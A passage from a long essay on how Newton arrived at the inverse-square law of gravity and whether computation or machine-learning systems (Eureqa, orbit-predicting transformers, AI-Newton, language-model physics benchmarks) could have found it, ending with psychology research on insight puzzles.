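Newton also had a more sensitive way to get the exponent. If a planet's orbit is slightly oval, the point farthest from the Sun may stay where it is or slowly move round. Proposition 45 of the *Principia*'s first book shows that, for a nearly circular orbit under a force proportional to *r* to the power *n*, the angle from one farthest point to the next is

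360°/√(3 + *n*)

When *n* is −2 this is exactly 360 degrees, so the orbit does not rotate. At −2.01 it is 361.8 degrees, and the farthest point would move almost two degrees each orbit. Astronomers saw no movement nearly that large in the planets' orbits, so *n* had to be very close to −2. The formula covers all nearly circular orbits and all powers of the distance, so Newton did not have to compute any individual orbit. Smith points out that Newton never inferred the law from the ellipse, although modern textbooks do. He knew that a roughly elliptical orbit does not imply a roughly inverse-square force. A pull that grows in proportion to distance also produces an ellipse, though one with the Sun at its centre.

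In *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature*, the physicist Emanuel Derman objects to the idea that a program could have found Newton's law by fitting a formula to data. Newton had no table of forces between masses to fit. He had Kepler's laws, and to explain them he needed a law of force, a law of motion and a way to combine them. Derman considers it "a wild fantasy" that regression could produce all this. He is right about what was missing from Kepler's data, but he exaggerates when he writes that Newton did no experiments and came up with his theories purely by thinking. Newton timed pendulums filled with gold, lead, sand, wheat and other materials to check that weight is proportional to mass.

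According to Dorling's *Reasoning from Phenomena* (1991), Newton deduced the force law from an empirical regularity and the laws of motion, which served as theoretical constraints. Neither was enough alone. The simplicity of the result then made the laws of motion more believable. Dorling thinks that most successful new theories in physics came from arguments of this form, but so did most of the unsuccessful ones.

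### Testing the law on the Moon

Newton could use the Moon to test whether the force that holds bodies in orbit was related to the weight of an apple, because the Moon and the apple are both near the Earth. The planets orbit the Sun, so their motions could not settle the question. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the apple is. If one inverse-square force acts on both, the Moon's acceleration should be 1/60², or 1/3600, of the apple's. Gravity at the surface is 9.81 metres per second squared, so the Moon's acceleration should be about 0.00273 metres per second squared.

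The Moon's actual acceleration can be calculated from the size and period of its orbit. The radius *r* is 60 Earth radii, or about 382 million metres, and the period *T* is 27.3 days, or 2.36 million seconds. The acceleration, 4π²*r*/*T*², is therefore 0.00271 m/s², within one percent of the inverse-square prediction. Newton compared distances fallen. Gravity at the Moon should be 1/60² as strong as at the Earth's surface, but a body falls 60² times as far in a minute as in a second, so the Moon should fall as far in a minute as an apple does in a second. Both fall about 4.9 metres.

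The calculation also works in reverse. Anomalous Readings (2017), a personal blog, derives the length of the month from the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface in a few lines of algebra. If the Moon is 60 Earth radii away, the 'month' is 27.2 days. Anomalous Readings asks why such a short calculation needed a Newton. The answer is probably that someone first had to think of the Moon as falling.

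The test also needed an accurate figure for the size of the Earth. In an early manuscript, Newton found that gravity at the surface was a little over 4,000 times as strong as the Moon's tendency to recede, instead of 3,600 times. His arithmetic was correct, but his figure for the Earth's size was too small. French surveyors supplied a better one around 1670. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, notes that prominent historians did not believe Newton's claim that he had the idea of universal gravity as early as 1666, from circular orbits. Gorelik responds with an imagined route to the law that needs only Galileo's knowledge and skill. This route doesn't prove what Newton worked out in his notebooks, but it suggests that a lack of computing power did not delay the law.

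Newton claimed much more than an inverse-square pull on the Moon. In his full theory, every particle attracts every other with a force proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. *How Facts & Problems Evolve when Natural Philosophies Change* (Descartes Agonistes, 2020) describes how strange this looked to a mechanical philosopher, who explained nature by particles in contact. The force weakens with distance but never vanishes, even across a galaxy.

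Newton's theory explained the constant in Kepler's third law. Simon's program BACON would record as a law that *D*³/*P*² is 1 for all the planets. For the moons of Jupiter, in the same units, the ratio is about 1/1047, which BACON could record as a second law with a different constant. In Newton's theory the ratio is proportional to the mass of the central body, so Jupiter has about 1/1047 of the Sun's mass. Nauenberg describes how Newton used the moons of Jupiter, Saturn and Earth to find the masses of those planets.

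### Motions beyond any human mind

If every body attracts every other, Kepler's laws cannot be exactly true, because the planets pull on each other and on the Sun, which moves a little in response. Newton realised this in the winter of 1684–85, early in his work on the *Principia*. He wrote that a planet traces a new orbit on each revolution, and that defining all these motions by exact laws that allow easy calculation "exceeds, if I am not mistaken, the force of any human mind".

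Smith reads the *Principia* as one long response to this problem. If nobody could compute the true motions, several theories would always fit the observations about equally well, as the seven orbit methods already did. Newton therefore treated the law of gravity as exact and calculated what would happen in simplified circumstances, such as a single planet acted on only by the Sun's gravity. Any systematic difference between this result and the real motion must then come from something the calculation left out. With a fitted curve, such a difference may only mean that the curve was poorly chosen.

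The discovery of Neptune is the best-known success of this strategy. By the mid-1840s Uranus was about two arcminutes from its calculated position, even after astronomers had allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each assumed that an unknown planet was responsible and worked out where it should be, and astronomers looked there and found it.

Newton proved general results about approximate orbits because he could not compute exact ones, which is the best evidence that scarce calculation shaped his theory. But it supports only a weak version of the claim that scarcity forces people to form theories. The makers of the other orbit methods had no more computing power than Newton, and they produced better tables. Astronomers had been short of computing power since antiquity, and for most of that time they had responded as these makers did. Newton also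 had the law of gravity, or most of it, before he wrote about the limits of the human mind. The difficulty of calculation influenced how he used and defended the law more than it led him to it.

### The Moon's apogee

The case for stalling is stronger, and it rests on a detail of the Moon's orbit. Astronomers call the Moon's farthest point from the Earth the apogee and its nearest the perigee. These two points, the apses, move round the Earth in about nine years, or 3.04 degrees for each orbit of the Moon.

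In Newton's theory, an obvious cause is the Sun, which also pulls on the Moon. Averaged over an orbit, the Sun reduces the net force pulling the Moon toward the Earth by about one part in 357. The reduction grows with the Moon's distance from the Earth, so the combined force falls off slightly faster than the inverse square, with an exponent of about −2.0084 near the Moon. Proposition 45's formula then gives 361.52 degrees from one apogee to the next, an advance of 1.52 degrees per orbit. Newton gave the same figure, as 1°31′28″, in a corollary to the proposition. The third edition adds that the Moon's apse moves about twice as fast.

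At one point Newton seems to have wondered whether the Earth's magnetism supplied the missing half. As Smith notes, Newton had rough evidence that magnetic force falls off almost as the cube of the distance, and such a force would rotate the orbit. But he treated its strength as unknown and did not set it to the value that would account for the missing half.

The gap was still there sixty years later. On 15 November 1747 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut told a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences that the inverse-square law was wrong (Bodenmann, 2010, *The 18th-century battle over lunar motion*), although ten years earlier he had helped to confirm Newton's prediction that the Earth is flattened at the poles. For the Moon he used the newer calculus of Leibniz and the Bernoullis, which reduced the problem of three bodies to four differential equations. Mathematicians could solve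 these only approximately. Clairaut repeated the calculation several times, and each time the apogee took 18 years to go round instead of the observed nine.

Clairaut proposed adding a small term, which Bodenmann gives as 1/*r*³, to the inverse-square law. The term would matter at the Moon's distance and almost vanish at the Sun's. By Proposition 45, it would produce the right motion if it were a little under one percent as strong as the main force at the Moon. But a 1/*r*³ term grows faster than the inverse-square force as the distance shrinks. At the Earth's surface, 60 times closer in, it would be about half as strong as the main force, and objects would fall far too fast to fit the Moon test.

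The other leading experts also doubted Newton's law. Leonhard Euler had already told the Berlin Academy in June 1747 that it needed correcting, though he objected that Clairaut's term would be too large for Mercury. Jean le Rond d'Alembert proposed that a magnetic force acted on the Moon. The naturalist Buffon defended the inverse-square law on metaphysical grounds, but a historian quoted by Bodenmann says he "contributed nothing to the mathematical work" that settled the matter.

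On 17 May 1749 Clairaut withdrew his proposal because he had found that some terms he had left out as too small were important. According to the nineteenth-century historian William Whewell, he discovered this while tracing the consequences of his own modified law. *Historical note*, a page on a University of Texas physics site, explains why the error was so hard to see. In the short calculation, the apses and the nodes (the points where the Moon's orbit crosses the plane of the Earth's) turn in opposite directions at the same rate, once every 18 years, which is nearly right for the nodes.

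Later astronomers wrote the answer as a series in *m*, the length of the month divided by the length of the year, or about 0.0748. Clairaut did not use this form, but it shows what went wrong:

| Term | Advance per orbit | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| (3/4)*m*² | 1.51° | 1.51° |
| (225/32)*m*³ | 1.06° | 2.57° |
| (4071/128)*m*⁴ | 0.36° | 2.93° |
| (265493/2048)*m*⁵ | 0.11° | 3.04° |

The second term is 70 percent as large as the first, so it can't be left out even though *m* is small. Each power of *m* is less than a tenth of the one before, but the coefficients grow almost as fast as the powers shrink. The later terms and the corrections for the orbit's shape and tilt are small and nearly cancel.

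The effect on opinion was large. In an essay for the Paris Academy's prize of 1752, Euler wrote that if calculation and observation disagreed, astronomers should suspect a mistake in the calculation before doubting Newton's law. Merz (1906) wrote that from then on Newton's theory "reigned supreme".

Sixty-two years passed between the *Principia* and Clairaut's retraction, but a shortage of computing accounts for only part of the delay. Huygens, Leibniz and Johann Bernoulli had opposed the theory from the start, and a force acting across empty space would have troubled them even with perfect predictions. Progress also depended more on finding a better method than on spending more hours on arithmetic. Whewell reports that Clairaut tried for a long time to build on Newton's work before starting afresh, and that the English, who would not start afresh, made no progress. Clairaut went from the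 wrong answer to the right one in about eighteen months without any better means of calculation.

Newton's theory was also open to repairs like Clairaut's because it gave no reason why the exponent should be 2. Dorling explains that later physicists derived the number from the three dimensions of space, which made an extra term much harder to accept. Even so, the nineteenth-century astronomers Asaph Hall and Simon Newcomb fitted an exponent of 2.0000001573 to account for an unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. By Proposition 45, this exponent adds about 42 arcseconds a century, almost exactly what they needed. This time the calculations were sound and the law was at fault, but the correct repair was general relativity rather than a new exponent.

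### What a computer would have changed

A modern computer would have helped little with the steps that led to the law of gravitation. The derivation from Kepler's third law takes a few lines, and so does the Moon test, for which Newton mainly needed a better measurement of the Earth. More precise tables from the seven orbit methods would not have shown which method was right, because all seven depended mainly on Tycho's observations.

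Computing power also cannot make up for data that lack the relevant information. The blogger titotal disputes a claim that a superintelligence shown three frames of a falling apple would rank Newton's gravity among the most likely laws. Calculation supports titotal's objection, because inverse-square gravity changes by about three parts in a million over a fall of ten metres, too little to distinguish it from a constant pull on ordinary film.

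A computer would have made the clearest difference to the problem of the Moon's apogee. A modern machine can simulate nine years of the Earth, Moon and Sun under the inverse-square law, in small steps, in a moment. The inputs are the lengths of the month and the year and the shape and tilt of the Moon's orbit, all of which Newton knew well enough. The simulated apogee would have gone round once in about nine years, and nobody would have needed magnetism or an extra term to explain its motion. This is close to certain because it follows from the equations. Newton's critics might then have accepted the theory decades earlier, but that is conjecture, and it is doubtful for those who objected to action at a distance.

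A simulation would not have explained the result the way Newton's formula partly does. It would show the apogee turning, and someone could remove the Sun and see it stop, but they would still have to find the connection with how quickly the force falls off. *The Nature of Scientific Proof in the Age of Simulations*, in American Scientist, describes how large astrophysics simulations have come to resemble experimental data in size and complexity, so they too need interpreting. On the other hand, if Newton had spent less time on calculations, he might have had more time for concepts. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, raises this possibility for physicists who now leave their calculations to AI.

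Whether a Newton with a computer would have looked for a law at all is much more speculative. The practical demand was for tables of the Moon's position, which sailors could use to find their longitude. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree of longitude, which for a lunar method meant predicting the Moon's position to about one arcminute. With enough observations, a computer could have fitted such a table without a theory of gravity. Wolfram (2024) observes that even today people calculate the positions of the Sun and Moon in a way conceptually close to epicycles, and to the gears of the Antikythera mechanism, an astronomical device some 2,000 years old.

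But Hooke had drawn Newton in with the prospect of finding the true curve of the planets' motions, not of making better tables. He wrote that the curve would expose the "lame shifts" astronomers used to approximate those motions. The best lunar tables of the next century also needed the theory. Tobias Mayer, the German astronomer who sent them to the British Board of Longitude in 1755, took the form of the Moon's irregularities from Euler's gravitational theory and adjusted their sizes to fit observations. In the terms of the first section, the theory defined the search space, and Mayer used the data to pick a candidate from it.

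Jupiter and Saturn show what a fit without the theory could have missed. By the 1720s astronomers knew that both planets were gradually drifting from their predicted places. Halley treated the drift as permanent in his tables, which was reasonable given the observations then available. In 1785 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed from the law of gravity that the drift was part of a cycle of nearly 900 years. Five of Jupiter's orbits take almost as long as two of Saturn's, so the planets keep passing each other in nearly the same places, and the small pulls between them add up for centuries before they reverse. At its peak the effect moves Saturn by 60 arcminutes, twice the apparent width of the Moon. A computer using Newton's law could have calculated the whole cycle for Halley in an afternoon, but one fitting only two centuries of observations without the law would very likely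 have continued the drift in the wrong direction.

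## Machines set to find the laws of motion

In April 2009 Cornell University announced a program, later known as Eureqa, that finds laws of physics in raw measurements. The engineer Hod Lipson and his graduate student Michael Schmidt had written it. Cornell's press release, *Being Isaac Newton* (2009), said that if Newton had owned a supercomputer, "he'd have had it watch apples fall" and work out the physics itself. Like BACON, Eureqa looks for formulas in columns of numbers, but it can build much more complicated ones, and much of its data came from real pendulums. Other researchers have since trained neural networks on orbits and put language models into simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics. Some of these systems arrive at laws of motion. How strongly this supports the case for search depends on what people gave the systems to start with.

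### How symbolic regression works

Ordinary regression takes a formula of fixed form, such as a straight line, and adjusts only its numbers to fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the form as well. Schmidt and Lipson (2009), in *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, did this by imitating evolution:

1. Combine variables, constants, arithmetic operations, sines and cosines at random into a first set of formulas.
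2. Score each formula against the data.
3. Keep the better formulas and discard the rest.
4. Make new formulas from the survivors, either by changing one symbol at random (mutation) or by joining part of one formula to part of another (crossover).
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the formulas are accurate enough.

The table below shows part of the ancestry of one successful formula. The data were points on an ellipse, for which *y*² + *cx*² stays constant. A perfect score is 0, and *c* stands for the constant the program was using at that step.

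| Score | Formula | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| −1.420 | *x* + *x* − *c* − *y* | random start |
| −1.018 | (*x* + *x*)·*x* − *y* − *c* | mutation |
| −0.914 | (*x* + *y* − *c*)·*y* + *c*·*x*·*x* | mutation |
| −0.069 | (*x* + *y* − sin *x*)·*y* + *c*·*x*·*x* | crossover |
| −0.014 | (*x* + *y* − *x*)·*y* + *c*·*x*·*x* | mutation |
| −0.005 | *y*·*y* + *c*·*x*·*x* | mutation |

The equation of an ellipse should not contain a sine, but for small *x* the sine is nearly equal to *x*, so it cancelled most of the unwanted term. The next mutation in the table cancelled the rest. Eureqa depends on such partial successes because its formulas could have up to 128 parts, which allows roughly 10¹⁰⁸ possible formulas. Quanta Magazine's *Powerful 'Machine Scientists' Distill the Laws of Physics From Raw Data* describes a further refinement, in which Eureqa favoured the data points that the current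 formulas fitted worst.

Scoring was the hardest part to design. Schmidt and Lipson wanted conservation laws, which are formulas whose value stays the same while a system moves. But sin²*x* + cos²*x* equals 1 for every *x*, and it is not a law of nature. They therefore required each formula to predict how the variables change together. If *y*² + 4*x*² stays constant, then at the point *x* = 1, *y* = 2, a small increase in *x* must come with a decrease in *y* twice as large. The program could check this prediction against the measurements, whereas sin²*x* + cos²*x* gave it no such prediction to check.

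A long enough formula can fit any data, including noise. Eureqa therefore returned a shortlist of about ten formulas, each the most accurate of its length. For the double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from the end of another, accuracy jumped at the 32-part formula, which was the exact law of conservation of energy. Formulas almost twice as long were only slightly more accurate. According to Schmidt and Lipson, the formula at the jump was an exact law in every experiment they ran. Such a jump is a much better guide to the right law than closeness of fit alone, which had favoured some wrong laws in astronomy.

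### What Schmidt and Lipson supplied

For a single pendulum at angle *θ* and angular speed *ω*, Eureqa's law has the form *ω*² − *k* cos *θ*. The first term comes from the pendulum's motion and the second from its height, so apart from a constant factor this is the pendulum's energy. Schmidt and Lipson had not built the concept of energy into the program, but they had chosen to measure angles and speeds, which largely determined the law it found. With positions alone, the program found that a pendulum moves in a circle. With speeds it found energy laws, and when they added accelerations it found Newton's second law as it applies to a pendulum.

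The results also depended on the choice of data. Eureqa settled on conservation of angular momentum when given fast, chaotic swings of the double pendulum, where gravity hardly matters and that law is only approximately true. It produced small-angle approximations from slow swings, and found the exact energy law only after Schmidt and Lipson combined the two kinds of data. When they removed sine and cosine from its building blocks, it wrote the pendulum's law with *θ*² and *θ*⁴ instead, matching the start of the series for a cosine. This was an impressive recovery, though a physicist would find the result harder to interpret. People also picked the final formula from the shortlist, and Schmidt said in the press release that going from the formula to the system's other equations still took "a human interpreter".

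Schmidt and Lipson claimed that Eureqa had no prior knowledge of physics, but Hillar and Sommer (2012) argued in *Comment on the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* that its scoring rule contained some. They showed by algebra that, for systems with more than two variables, the rule as published gives every formula a perfect score. Schmidt and Lipson must therefore have used a different rule. The most likely candidate follows from Hamilton's equations, a nineteenth-century reformulation of Newton's mechanics, or, with one sign reversed, from Newton's second law.

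The algebra is correct, but the objection that physics was built into the search is stronger for some systems than for others. For a single pendulum, the reconstructed rule with the first sign requires only that the formula stay constant as the pendulum moves, which is calculus, not physics. With several moving parts, the rule applies the same requirement to one position and its speed separately from the rest, which does draw on Hamilton's mechanics.

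If a program like Eureqa received the heights and speeds of falling apples, it would presumably return *v*² + 19.6*h*, which stays constant during a fall. Galileo already knew roughly this. Like the film of a falling apple in the previous section, the data would not show the inverse-square law and would include nothing about the Moon.

### Why a hard problem can have easy cases

Eureqa took 30 to 40 hours on 32 processors to find the law of the double pendulum, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the length of the law. Schmidt and Lipson cut the search to seven or eight hours by starting it with pieces of the formulas for simpler systems. But a method that is fast in every case is unlikely. In *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, Virgolin and Pissis (2022) proved that this kind of search is NP-hard, as many in the field had assumed. This means that a fast method for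 it would also yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, had already proved a related result about laws of motion. Their classical version concerns a system that jumps at random among a finite number of states, as a molecule might switch between shapes. The law of motion is a table of the jump rates. The experimenter has a snapshot that gives, for every starting state, the probability of every final state after a certain time. The problem is to find a table of rates that could have produced the snapshot, or to show that none could.

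If a clock's minute hand points to 12 in one photograph and to 3 in the next, it may have moved a quarter of a turn, or one and a quarter. The probabilities in the snapshot can also go through cycles, and we can't tell from the snapshot how many full turns each cycle has made. Only some combinations of turns give a valid table, with no negative rates. Checking one combination is quick, but even if each cycle can have only zero or one extra turn, 50 cycles allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. A computer checking a billion a second would need 13 days for these, and about 40 trillion years for 100 cycles. Cubitt and colleagues showed how to turn a logic puzzle known to be NP-hard into a snapshot, so a fast method for all snapshots would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

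This is a theorem about the worst case. It rules out a method that is fast for every possible system (unless, contrary to common belief, NP-hard problems can be solved quickly), but particular systems may still be easy. Finding the shortest round trip through a hundred cities is also NP-hard in general, but if the cities lie on a circle, the shortest trip visits them in order around it. Cubitt and colleagues point out that checking every combination works well for small systems, including many current quantum experiments. They also treat fundamental theories as a separate case, because theoretical considerations may restrict the form of the equations.

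The known laws of physics have features that make the search easier. Udrescu and Tegmark, in *AI Feynman*, exploit symmetry and separability. A formula is separable if it splits into parts with fewer variables. Suppose a neural network fitted to the data shows that doubling one mass always doubles the force. A program can then divide the force by that mass and look for a shorter formula in the remaining variables. This is like the lock in the first section whose dials click one at a time. Their program recovered all 100 equations they took from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*. But physicists had already found these equations, so they may well be simpler than the ones nobody has found yet.

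Cubitt and colleagues ask why the dynamics people encounter are so much easier than the general case, and whether some physical principle excludes the hard ones. In *Computers' inability to find physical laws is a clue to math's relationship to reality*, published in Science News, Tom Siegfried wonders whether people have some special ability instead. The theorem gives no reason to think so, and physicists have no fast method for all systems either.

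### A network that predicts orbits

Eureqa produces formulas that people can read. A neural network trained to predict orbits produces only positions, so it is much harder to tell whether it has learned anything like a law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by imitating the step from Kepler to Newton. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict each planet's next position from its earlier ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

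Because Kepler could also predict orbits, Vafa and colleagues needed a test of whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics. They reasoned that someone who understands mechanics can learn a new mechanical quantity from a few examples, so they trained the network a little further on such quantities and checked its predictions for the remaining cases. In one version, the quantities were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities, which under Newton's laws determine how the planets will move. The network often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for similar ones.

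They then asked it for the force itself. With the true forces at 1 percent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, the network predicted the others badly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used symbolic regression to find formulas that matched its answers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas. One was

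*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

and another was

*F* ∝ sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁)

Three of the five did not contain the distance *r*. For comparison, the same test was run on a simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from its outputs every time.

These formulas do not show that the network had adopted them as laws, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any numbers it receives. A strange formula may only mean that the numbers follow no simple pattern. Vafa and colleagues think that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for one task and fail on the next. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks often reconstructed a wrong position that had the same legal next moves as the real one, so they had learned enough about the board to do what their training rewarded.

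A star pulls a heavier planet more strongly, but the planet is also harder to move, so its orbit reveals almost nothing about its mass. Even Newton could not have calculated the force from the positions alone, so one could object that the force test was unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two force values from each test system in the extra training. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the masses dropped out, and the network still failed.

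They also tried three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text certainly included Newton's law. Each model received the positions of a planet and a few force values, which were not labelled as forces. Most of their predictions were poor too, so training on text that included the law evidently did not ensure that a model would use it where it applied.

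### What it took to get Newton's force

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to choices in the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 numbered bins, and a network starts out with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned the layout of the bins only roughly.

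A short calculation suggests that the bins are also so wide that rounding almost hides the effect of the force over one weekly step. Each bin is about 0.014 AU wide. In a week, the Sun's gravity shifts the Earth about 0.014 AU, or one bin, from a straight-line continuation of its last two weekly positions. For Jupiter the shift is 27 times smaller.

Liu and colleagues trained new networks on exact coordinates from simpler simulated orbits, adding some noise so that small errors would not build up. When a network was given the last 100 positions, the size and shape of the ellipse could be read from its internal activity with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with an R² of about 0.9. When it was given only the last two, the force could be read more accurately than the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.999. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.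 The Keplerian network predicted better over long stretches, so choosing on accuracy alone would have favored it.

This shows that such networks can represent Newton's force. But limiting the network to two positions builds in the assumption that a planet's position and velocity are enough to determine what comes next, which was a large part of what Newton added to Kepler. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could find the force only because they knew to look for it, and that the network does not output an equation. They also did not repeat the test of learning new quantities from a few examples, so the force may be present in the network without being available for other tasks.

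Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, supplied the physics more openly. They trained orbit-predicting networks to output angular momentum as well, whose constancy is equivalent to Kepler's area rule, and the forecasts improved. In a separate experiment, networks predicted the next 20 seconds of a pendulum's motion from two images. The typical error in the angle fell from about 50 degrees to 13 when the network calculated the motion from a learned energy function. The formula for kinetic energy was built in, so the network had to learn only how potential energy depends on position. Christou and colleagues warn that making a network's output of a physical quantity more accurate does not necessarily improve its long-range predictions.

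### Derman's argument and the newest systems

As the previous section described, Emanuel Derman objects that regression could not have replaced Newton, who needed a law of force, a law of motion and a way to combine them. Derman argues that to match Newton, a machine would have to start from Kepler's laws and find all three by regression. His criticism applies well to Eureqa, which found one formula for one apparatus at a time. It also applies well to the orbit networks, because in every test of them, people who already had the concept of force either supplied its values or looked for it.

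AI-Newton, a system from Peking University, is a harder case for Derman. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025) gave it 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and orbiting bodies. The inputs were the objects, their geometry, the settings of each experiment, and noisy positions and times, but not mass, energy or force. The system defined velocity as the rate of change of position, and mass by how far a ball stretches a particular spring when hung from it. It could then use these concepts in later experiments.

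The system also repaired laws that failed in new cases. It found that the energy of motion stays constant in collisions, but this failed for balls on springs. It then searched for a simple extra term that would restore the law, and found the energy stored in the spring. By adding further terms for gravity, it reached the general conservation of energy. On average it arrived at about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law and the law of gravitation. From the second law, one can derive the much longer equation for a ball attached to a spring on a slope, which would be very hard to find by direct search.

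This connected set of laws and definitions goes well beyond what Derman thought regression could do. He can fairly reply that *AI-Newton* is more than regression, since it stores concepts, extends old laws to new cases and simplifies its results with algebra. Its designers also did much of the preparation. They decided that objects can have fixed properties such as mass, programmed the system to turn conserved quantities into concepts, and chose experiments that separate one effect from another, whereas Newton had far messier material. *AI-Newton* sometimes found a second definition of mass, based on how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. Because the two definitions gave the same numbers, it kept only one. Newton thought this agreement important enough to test with pendulums.

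Language models need a different kind of test, because Newton's laws are in their training data. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, such as forces that reverse over time or come from invisible particles. A model could place test particles, record their motion, and fit the constants in its proposed laws. It then submitted a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion, and it had to do well on both to pass.

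Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26 percent of the worlds on a single attempt and half within five. GPT-5.5 predicted the motion more accurately but passed fewer worlds, 22 percent on a single attempt. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a type of law early and then refine the numbers. Both models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as an extra dimension. Later models will probably score higher, since GPT-5.4, the version before GPT-5.5, passed less than 1 percent.

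Unlike *DiscoverPhysics*, *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did not tell the models that there was a law to find. It put 12 models into simulated rooms with balls and boxes and invited them to explore. Fourteen of the rooms had one altered law. The models could push things around and build their own instruments. A report counted as a discovery only if it stated the law correctly and supported it with experiments. GPT-6-Astra achieved this in 16.7 percent of its runs, and the other 11 models never did. Claude Opus 5 identified the law equally often, but none of its reports had adequate evidence.

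In one room a red ball kept accelerating northward, except for a short pause whenever the model pushed or threw something. GPT-6-Astra saw the ball restart, postponed its planned collision test, and worked out the rule. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart but continued with its plan.

Noticing what to investigate was only part of the difficulty. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to just 28.6 percent. Its claims were nearly always well supported, but they often left out part of the law. In another room, where red balls attracted each other, GPT-6-Astra established the attraction between the balls it tested, but not how the force changed with distance or whether other red balls attracted each other too.

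## Insight puzzles: is the sudden solution more than search over memory?

In most of the cases so far, people chose the variables and concepts before a program began to search. How people find new ones is hard to study because nobody can predict when a scientist will do it. Psychologists therefore use small puzzles that most people first see in an unhelpful way. A solver tries the obvious approaches, gets stuck, and then may suddenly see the answer. The Gestalt psychologists, a German school of the early twentieth century, called this step restructuring. Ohlsson (1990) defined it in *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry* as a change in how the solver represents the problem. Psychologists still disagree about whether restructuring needs its own process or whether search and memory are enough.

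### Nine dots and a checkerboard

The nine-dot problem is to draw four straight lines through all the dots in a three-by-three square without lifting the pen. Readers who don't know the answer may want to try it before going on.

Most people draw along the sides of the square and end up one dot short. If the dots are numbered 1 to 9 like the keys of a telephone, one solution starts at 7, goes up through 4 and 1, and continues past the square by the distance between neighboring dots. The second line runs diagonally down through 2 and 6 to a point the same distance to the right of 9. The third runs back along the bottom through 9 and 8 to 7, and the fourth goes diagonally up through 5 to 3. Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues report in *Modelling insight* that fewer than 5 percent of people find a solution.

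The mutilated checkerboard is an 8-by-8 board with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining 62 squares?

People usually start by laying dominoes, and they always fail. But dominoes can cover a complete board in 12,988,816 ways, so fifty failures on the damaged board give little reason to think that the next attempt must fail too. The proof that it must fail uses the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. No arrangement can work, and the same argument holds for a board of any even width.

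A computer can check every arrangement on a board this small, but the work grows quickly with the board's size. In resolution, a basic method of automated reasoning, even the shortest proof grows exponentially with the board's width. Short proofs become possible if the program can introduce additional variables, according to the encyclopedia article *Mutilated chessboard problem*. The colour argument similarly adds a property, colour, that is not part of the rules about dominoes.

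In *Creative Solutions to Problems*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1999) used the puzzle to define creativity in a solution rather than in a person. He called a solution creative if it involves concepts found neither in the statement of the problem nor in the general knowledge surrounding it. Whether a solution is creative therefore depends on how someone poses the puzzle. Counting colours is creative on a plain grid, but much less so on a chessboard, where the colours are already visible.

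### Feelings of warmth

Simon's general theory of problem solving predicts that people will notice their progress, because they compare their present position with the goal and prefer moves that reduce the difference, as in the children's game of "getting warmer". Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, tested this by asking participants every 15 seconds how close they felt to the solution. Participants answered by marking a three-centimetre line that ran from cold to hot.

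One of the insight problems was to find the day on which water lilies cover half a lake, given that they double in area every day and cover the whole lake on day 60 (the answer is day 59). In the first experiment, with usable data from 19 people, Metcalfe and Wiebe compared such problems with multistep puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves discs between pegs. The second, with 39 people, used school algebra instead. Warmth rose gradually during the algebra but hardly at all during the insight problems until the solver found the answer. The difference was modest. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between the type of problem and the rise in warmth was about 0.25 in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. A correlation of 0.35 means that if we pick one algebra problem and one insight problem that the same person solved, warmth rose more on the algebra problem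 about two times in three.

People were also poor at predicting their own success with insight problems. They expected to solve 59 percent of them and solved 34 percent, while for algebra they expected 73 percent and solved 55 percent. They could tell fairly well which algebra problems they would solve (a correlation of 0.40), but their predictions for insight problems were hardly better than chance (0.08). The group's success rate predicted an individual's results on the insight problems much better (0.77), so some of these problems were reliably harder than others, but people couldn't tell which.

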